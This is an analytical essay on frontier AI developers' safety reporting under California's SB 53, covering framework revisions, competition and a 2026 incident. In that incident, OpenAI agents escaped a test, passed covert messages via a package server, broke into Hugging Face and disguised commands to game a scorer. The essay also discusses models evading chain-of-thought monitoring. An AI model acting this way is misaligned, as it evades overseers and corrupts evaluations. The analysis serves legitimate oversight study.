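| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Roughly matches a human expert on long tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

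The Midas Project's September complaint concerned GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in June, July and September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these models' system cards assign no tier in any category. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

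It is less clear than the complaint suggests whether OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers. Forlini describes a commitment to assign each model a tier in all four categories and to take different precautions at each tier. The framework's wording is looser. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. It did not expressly promise to publish them, and it tied no precautions to a specific tier. It also could not have published a tier for harmful manipulation, because it has not defined any for that category. It describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern a model's ability to improve AI systems.

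But the complaint doesn't depend on an express promise. OpenAI also wrote that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it equates with the transparency report that SB 53 requires. The law requires that report to summarise them. If OpenAI picks a tier as part of its assessment, the tier is an obvious result to include. OpenAI could answer that a summary need not include every result, or that its ratings under the Preparedness Framework convey the same information.

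In cybersecurity, the definition of Tier 2 closely follows that of OpenAI's High rating, and Tier 3 closely follows Critical. Anyone who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can therefore work out that it belongs in Tier 3.

The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, as the Midas Project points out. The closest category is AI self-improvement, in which a model rates High if it matches a good mid-career research engineer. That rating gives some idea of whether a model can handle long, complex projects, but not of whether it could do so while evading the people who monitor it.

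OpenAI did publish related results. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that in realistic browsing and office settings the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls. This is good news about Astra's tendencies, but only relative to an earlier model, and a model can misbehave less often than its predecessor while being better at hiding it. OpenAI also concluded from its tests that auditors need methods that go beyond examining the chain of thought. A reader might reasonably ask whether Astra can evade chain-of-thought monitoring, an ability that is part of the description of Tier 2.

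Readers of the Astra report thus got data about the model's behaviour but not OpenAI's overall judgement of whether the model could escape control. If OpenAI had said that it could not determine the tier, readers would at least have learned that the available tests could not settle the question.

The missing loss-of-control tier is only weak evidence that Astra is hard to control. Under the unravelling argument, silence should count as bad news. But OpenAI also left out the cyber tier, after it had already announced its worst possible cyber rating, so it cannot have been hiding bad news there. A general decision to report under the older framework would explain all the missing tiers.

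Outsiders cannot tell from the published documents whether this is a fault or, if so, what kind. If OpenAI assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier but left it out of the report, it omitted part of the required summary. It could have recorded the tier in its confidential report to the European Commission's AI Office, although this is speculation. If OpenAI never reviewed the tiers, it broke a commitment, because the framework describes that review as part of deciding whether to accept a risk. If it treats its published alignment tests as the loss-of-control assessment, it may have complied. In the two complaints as Nolan and Forlini report them, the Midas Project does not accuse OpenAI of publishing a false test result.

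### A binding framework and a detailed one

OpenAI has sensible reasons for keeping two frameworks. The laws define catastrophic risk and set computing thresholds in ways that may not suit the company's own safety work. OpenAI also wants to revise the Preparedness Framework as its practices develop, and to include practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI describes the newer document as applying the relevant parts of its approach to specific regulatory obligations.

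But the division may also make some promises harder to enforce. The safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute come from the Preparedness Framework, which Nolan's report treats as legally binding. The Frontier Governance Framework did not yet exist in February, but OpenAI has since named it as its statutory framework. In it, OpenAI promises only to tailor its precautions to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate". A critic who complained about the same safeguards now could still argue that OpenAI had made misleading statements about its precautions, but would find it harder to argue that OpenAI had broken its statutory framework.

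Anthropic separated its commitments in a similar way. Gallagher writes that just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework much thinner than its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding precautions to them, while the more detailed commitments remain in the voluntary policy. Gallagher does not accuse Anthropic of violating SB 53, and predicts that an auditor would probably find the company in compliance because the framework is so easy to satisfy.

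Anthropic then dropped its central commitment to pause development from the voluntary policy in February. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under the old policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a very costly slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His account suggests that a developer can more easily admit that a model is dangerous if the admission has no consequences for it, but that readers then learn less about what the developer will do in response.

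### Complaints about Google, xAI and Meta

The Midas Project's complaint about Google concerns an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. Google released the update on 12 February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

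When the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google's additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

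That is plausible but not established. Reasoning modes generally spend more computing power on each answer, which can raise a score without a new model. If Gallagher is right, people used a new model for seven days while Google pointed them to results for the old one, and the spokesperson's first answer was false. If Google is right, its framework may still have required new evaluations, because such a jump seems clearly to be a material increase in performance. Google may have met that requirement with the additional evaluations, since in the quoted passage it promises to run them, not to publish them. Even then, its readers had no new results for a system that reasoned much better than the one in the old report. Gallagher criticises Google for evading its own framework but does not specifically allege that it violated SB 53.

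The xAI case is the easiest to judge, but it predates the law. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Drew covered the episode in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* the week Governor Newsom signed SB 53, three months before companies had to comply with it.

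xAI's explanation resembles OpenAI's in February. In both cases a model appeared to trigger a rule, and the company then said that the rule was narrower than its wording suggested. Outsiders could identify the conflict at xAI within minutes because both the limit and the score were numbers. They could not do the same for GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had no threshold for long-range autonomy.

Nobody appears to have made a comparable complaint about Meta under SB 53. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Such a change can worry readers without breaking SB 53, which allows revisions that a company publishes and justifies.

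The number of complaints is a poor guide to which developer complies best. Most of these allegations come from a single watchdog, which can only catch conflicts that appear in public documents, so it has less to find when a company promises and publishes little.

### What the Attorney General has done

In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but could not comment on investigations or confirm whether one existed. By December, Bonta had announced no action on either of the Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI.

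Attorney General Bonta's public actions against OpenAI concern the attack on Hugging Face. He announced a formal investigation of the incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks around the start of October. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, but doesn't mention SB 53 or the Midas Project. Bonta filed a lawsuit over the attack in November. The caption of California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

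His silence on the two complaints is hard to interpret. He may be investigating them privately, may think they are weak, or may have prioritized the Hugging Face attack because it harmed another company. The $1 million cap on each penalty also gives his office little financial reason to litigate over the meaning of a phrase.

Until a court rules, developers cannot know how courts will interpret an unclear commitment. If courts accept a developer's later account of what it meant, vague wording will protect developers with little downside. Developers will have a strong reason to fix ambiguities before releasing a model if courts hold them to what a reasonable reader would have understood. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argues that this is not much to ask under a law that lets each company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. In the February system card, OpenAI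 promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the Preparedness Framework.

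## Does competition make reporting worse?

Competition could make reports less informative by leading developers to spend less time on testing, publish late or not at all, or loosen the standards they report against. All three have happened at companies that compete closely, but nobody has shown that competition was the cause. Every large developer has strong rivals, so researchers can't compare them with one that faces little competition. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from credit ratings, and economists disagree about it.

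### Less time to test

A developer racing a rival has a reason to shorten testing, because testing takes up part of the time between training a model and selling it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test recent models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Readers usually can't check such accounts against the published reports, which seldom include how much time the evaluators had.

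Lack of time weakens elicitation. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, as in the earlier example, an evaluator with time for only three attempts has a 73% chance of seeing no success. With time for ten attempts, that chance falls to 35%.

A shorter schedule also favours automated tests. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post, that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It had therefore built automated evaluations to keep up with "this faster cadence", and kept expert-led "deep dives" to check that these tests measured the right things.

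Automated tests can make reports more timely because a developer can repeat them for every update. This would help in cases like Claude Mythos Preview, where a newer checkpoint did better than the older one on AISI's simulated attack. But Anthropic could not settle its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1 with automated tests. It settled the decision with expert sessions, which are harder to speed up. OpenAI attributed its faster schedule to advances in reasoning models and did not mention rivals, but a company under competitive pressure would have the same reason to automate.

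### Late and missing reports

Three releases in 2025 became the standard examples of late or missing reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

Readers lost more in some of these cases than in others. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, so reports on stronger models gave some idea of its limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were their developers' best models, and people used them for weeks without a report. Late reports are also less useful because many customers and journalists form their opinion of a model within days of its release.

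Competition could explain the timing, since all three companies were releasing models in quick succession. But a disagreement about what counts as a full release could also explain Google's delay, and a developer with few safety staff might report late even without close competitors.

Since January 2026, OpenAI has published system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, though a week earlier it had pointed users of the improved Deep Think mode to older results. xAI's record is harder to assess, because its low grade for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index depends on more than whether it published reports. In 2026, the Midas Project complained about safeguards and omissions at OpenAI, but not about a missing report.

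This looks like progress, at least for OpenAI and Google. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, so publishing three weeks late would now risk a penalty. OpenAI could still make its argument about GPT-4.1, because the law requires no report for a model trained with less computing power than its threshold.

### Standards that change between reports

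A "below threshold" verdict depends on where the threshold is, and that can change within months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, a model reached the higher biological threshold if it could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July, under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the model had to substitute for scarce specialists, but the damage only had to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. Requiring the model to substitute for specialists makes the threshold harder to reach, while lowering the required damage makes it easier. Someone comparing the September verdict on Mythos 5.1 with a verdict from February would need to know about both changes.

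A developer's own account of a revision should tell readers about such changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often it does. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with their changelogs and announcements. Only seven developers had published more than one version. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments through them.

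He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

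For a third of the changes, the answer was "partly". The developer had mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without explaining what had changed. Zhu therefore calculated a strict rate, which counts these partial announcements as silent, and a lenient rate, which does not:

strict silent revision rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

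lenient silent revision rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

| Revision | Developer's account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
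| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | 88 | – | – |

The rates cover only the eight revisions for which the developer published an account. xAI published no account of its four revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 material changes. In that revision, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general criterion of acceptable risk. The numerical limit had let outsiders spot a conflict with Grok Code Fast 1 within minutes.

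Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers this share to about 48% of all material changes, so many frameworks gained commitments while their existing ones became looser. The 75% figure also includes commitments that became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

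On the strict measure, developers were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. In 2025, for example, OpenAI dropped a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access to its models. It kept a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, but none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the dropped commitment. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A model that doubled the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress would have reached the old threshold, but readers can't be sure it would reach the new one.

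### How much weight the figures can bear

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model coded them first, and Zhu, who had designed the coding rules and held the hypothesis, individually checked 244 of the 710 rows. He accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction. Further runs of the model produced codes that differed from his on many rows, and he re-examined 249 of those. All the models used for coding came from Anthropic, one of the developers in the study, though the results don't look especially favorable to Anthropic.

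The coders agreed well on which changes were material but less well on which ones the developer had announced. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items, their agreement with Zhu on this second question was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether a change was fully or partly announced. The strict rates on the sample were still similar, at 52% and 55% for the two models and 58% for Zhu.

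The result also depends on how finely one divides a framework. If one announced change is enough to count a whole section as announced, the strict rate falls from 64% to 49%. The 64% also excludes the five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full, and its redline showed all five material changes. Without the redline, two of those changes would have counted as silent on the strict measure.

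The finding that developers say less about weakenings is less certain than the overall rate. On the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears (33% against 30%), so developers mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings but described them more vaguely. Zhu's statistical test treats changes within one revision as independent, which makes the result look more precise than it is. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, though in one it is only two percentage points. If the gap were equally likely to go either way in each revision, at least seven of the eight would go the same way about 7% of the time.

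None of this shows that competition caused the changes, because Zhu did not measure how much competition each developer faced. A researcher would need to compare revisions made when a rival was close behind with those made when the developer had a comfortable lead. Other causes are plausible. Microsoft went from discussing how to improve its framework every six months to every twelve, and said it did so to align with regulatory obligations. The staff who write changelogs may also describe broad themes and overlook individual commitments, although Zhu points out that this would not explain why changelogs are vaguer about weakened commitments. He does not infer any intent to conceal.

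### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers say openly that their rivals' behaviour affects their standards. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes conditions that limit it. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

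Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on a scale of 10 and a careless rival's rate 3. If OpenAI concluded that the rival had already created most of the danger, the last condition would let it drop to 4. Other developers with similar clauses could then do the same, so the least careful company would set the minimum for all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively over time. Google DeepMind also introduced such a comparison in version 3.0 of its framework, which lets the added risk relative to competitors inform deployment decisions.

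Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause training if a model in development became too capable for the security measures in place. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed, and to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

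Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company would accept a limit if all the others did but loses by accepting it alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

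This is direct evidence that competition led a developer to loosen a standard, because the company gives competition as its reason. It is much weaker evidence that the change made the world less safe. Anthropic is right that one company's pause achieves little if a less careful company immediately takes its place. Its argument is weaker if a pause would slow the others too, perhaps by embarrassing them or prompting legislation. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it.

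*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, offers a different defence, pointing out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this account, readers who thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause were mistaken, and the new version describes its intentions more accurately. But breaking a promise still hurts a company if it must abandon the promise publicly, but not if the promise lapses when a rival catches up.

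The revision also had mixed effects on what readers learn. Anthropic dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and did not mention this in its account of the revision. But it promised a new Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. It also aims to have independent experts review these reports. Competition may have led Anthropic to publish more about its models even as it made weaker promises about its conduct.

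Such clauses also make one developer's duties depend on what its rivals disclose. OpenAI would struggle to confirm that a competitor lacks comparable safeguards if the competitor has published nothing about its safeguards. OpenAI may also keep its own safeguards stricter than it needs to if it relies on a report that overstates a rival's, or relax them too far if the report understates the rival's.

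### What happened when credit-rating agencies got a new competitor

Credit-rating agencies give companies letter grades for how likely they are to repay their debts. Companies pay for their own ratings and want high ones, but the investors who read them for free want accuracy. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Because Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, economists could compare ratings under stronger and weaker competition.

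Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger share. A typical increase in Fitch's share, about 14 percentage points, was associated with a one-step upgrade for roughly one company in five. With stricter controls, the estimate fell to one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating. As Fitch's share grew, the ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

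The most relevant result is that, in one version of the analysis, ratings predicted default less well when competition from Fitch was stronger. When Fitch's share was low, companies with a poor ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good ("investment grade") one. When its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. If 1% of companies default, about the rate in the sample, and half have a good rating, then a company with a good rating would have a 0.23% chance of default under weak competition and a 0.63% chance, almost three times as high, under strong competition.

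Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that an agency with more competitors expects less future profit from a reputation for accuracy, so it invests less in that reputation. They also tested several other explanations. Defaults did not seem harder to predict in the industries where Fitch grew, since accounting figures predicted them just as well there. Companies also had little room to shop around for the most generous agency, because the two older agencies rated almost all public corporate bonds whether or not the company paid.

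In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings, which casts doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings. For government debt, the effect seems to depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* finds that the older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business, which gives some reason to think a law like SB 53 could do the same for AI reports.

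Unlike a rating agency, which sells its judgement to the company it judges, an AI developer judges its own model and sells the model. A customer who dislikes an AI report can't hire another developer to write a better one about the same model. But competition's effect on reputation may carry over. In the earlier invented example, a developer that shaded a report faced an expected reputational loss of $40 million, about what it would gain by releasing its model a week early. If competition halved the profits that a good reputation protects, the expected loss would be $20 million, or less than four days' gain. If competition also doubled the value of each day's head start, even a two-day advantage would make shading profitable.

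Competition could equally make getting caught more damaging, since customers who lose trust in a developer can leave only if they have somewhere else to go. But some customers, such as a bank that buys a model to answer its customers' questions, may care too little about a slanted biology report to leave over it.

### When rivals improve each other's reports

Becker and Milbourn cite markets in which competition improved information. One study found positive effects among equity analysts, who advise investors on shares. Another found that ratings of insurers became more informative when a second agency entered a market previously served by one. Investors pay indirectly for equity analysts' advice, and can soon check the analysts' short-term predictions. Many bonds, by contrast, have ten or even twenty years to run when an agency first rates them.

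Readers of AI reports rarely pay for them, and they get quick feedback on only some claims. If a developer exaggerates its model's ability to find software flaws, customers will find out within days and may switch to a rival. If it understates the model's ability to help with a pathogen, customers may never notice. Competition should therefore limit exaggeration of useful skills more than it limits false reassurance about biological weapons.

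Developers can also compete on openness. When one company publishes something, its rivals can no longer easily claim that doing so is impractical. Stelling and colleagues give this as a reason to compare safety frameworks publicly. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The potential gain is largest in risk governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. These figures show how much developers could learn from each other, but not that competition makes them do it. A company might copy the easy practices and leave out those that could delay a release.

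Rivals also have the expertise to criticise each other. After xAI released Grok 4 without a report, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly objected. Their employers had an interest in making xAI look careless, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing. xAI published its model card the following month, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. These examined harmful tendencies more than dangerous capabilities, so they did not check verdicts like "below CB-2". Such exchanges could still address a weakness of self-reporting, because a rival has no commercial reason to choose easy tests. But a rival may have a reason to choose unfair tests, and two companies that test each other regularly may learn to go easy on each other. Readers would therefore still need to know the test conditions.

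## Does reporting hold up during a crisis?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face first disclosed the attack three days after it ended, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later. The most detailed accounts were published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. They contained far more information than a typical system card, including that people inside OpenAI had seen warning signs in May.

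### Who knew what, and when

The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks on their own using software tools. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began using an internal server for software packages to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw examples of both late that month.

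OpenAI had more chances to notice the problem before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using the server as a message board during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the server. It told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw the next day and resumed testing on 7 July.

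OpenAI writes in its technical report that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board in early July, although staff had identified it a week earlier.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous AI agents that involved more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had notified law enforcement but did not know which model the agents used. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted one that anybody could download. Either explanation would have made readers think of a human attacker.

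OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in this description. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its network, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

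| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet | August |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the message board | August |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI found a break-in to its package server and told JFrog about the flaw | August |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion | 16 July |
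| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face | 21 July |

OpenAI published the attribution within about a day of making it, which is fast for a company investigating its own failure. The long delays involved events that some employees had seen but whose importance the company had not recognised. A stricter publication deadline would not have shortened these delays much, because a company can't report a danger it has not recognised.

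It is hard to tell whether the public would have learned of the attack without Hugging Face. OpenAI found the stolen credentials through its own alert, so it might have discovered the break-in anyway. But it would have had to decide whether to disclose an attack that no outsider knew about.

### The first accounts

OpenAI (2026) called its findings of 21 July preliminary and corrected or expanded several of them over the following weeks. It first described the more capable of the two models it named as a "pre-release model", which suggested that customers might soon use it. On 28 July, it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

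The first post also said, "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." This was true, but readers could easily have thought that OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. OpenAI's technical report later dated the alert to 19 July, six days after the attack ended. The activity that triggered the alert targeted OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

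*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the companies' next accounts. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July that ran to 23 printed pages. A day later, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. In them, it named the package software its agents had exploited and disclosed that they had used four accounts on four other services, details missing from Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face had to correct its timeline to make clear that the agents had broken into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, not into Modal itself. Neither company could have given a complete account alone, because each could see only part of the attack.

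By then OpenAI was under pressure to publish more. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) says OpenAI promised a technical report but initially gave no date.

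State officials acted before that report existed. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, they asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, to protect whistleblowers and to stop running this kind of cyber test. Relying on "public reporting", they wrote that the agents had wanted to steal an answer key, an explanation the outside investigators later revised. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, made a bigger mistake by stating that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, when OpenAI had publicly said the week before that it had not.

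Despite these errors, OpenAI had good reason not to wait. Other companies needed to know quickly that AI agents could carry out such an attack, and Hugging Face hadn't identified the attacker in its first disclosure. But people form opinions from the first account, so a developer that publishes early needs to clearly separate what it has confirmed from its best guesses.

### What the outside investigators added

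OpenAI let two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee come to its offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

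OpenAI and METR gave different accounts of the motive. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's summary of 26 August still calls looking up solutions online a main motive, but it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer.

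A developer can stop agents from stealing answers by protecting the answers better, but agents that study and manipulate their scorer can make the results in evaluation reports unreliable. The investigators found that over 7% of the transcripts they reviewed contained entries in which an agent had disguised the command it was running. The disguises they found were all small, obvious experiments, but evaluators use these transcripts to check how a model achieved its score.

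METR also explained what it could not check. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message board's origins in May and the later attacks on OpenAI's own network. METR's investigation also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

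More access improved the result. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set. By the end of six days on site, they had about 1,300 transcripts and had substantially revised their findings. They estimate that these transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the attack.

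Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and acknowledged that it made errors they did not notice for some time. They could partly cross-check their counts, which come from large datasets. Their descriptions of the agents' reasoning deserve more caution because they depend more on what the AI analysts highlighted.

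OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said that, apart from omissions it had marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement while drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

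A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. The criticism is fair, but the investigators still corrected OpenAI's public explanation on an important question, which they could not have done from published documents.

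### Dangers that a release report misses

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary published by Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the attack. A research prototype accounted for most of the rest, and SB 53 would not have required a public report on it because OpenAI did not release it. The law's confidential summaries of internal risks are usually quarterly, which is too slow for an attack that lasted a few days.

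A report on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have filled the gap either, because developers usually test a model by giving separate copies of it separate tasks and reporting how often it succeeds. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries and achieved things that METR concluded they could not have managed alone. An accurate score for one isolated agent would have given readers little information about what 700 could do together.

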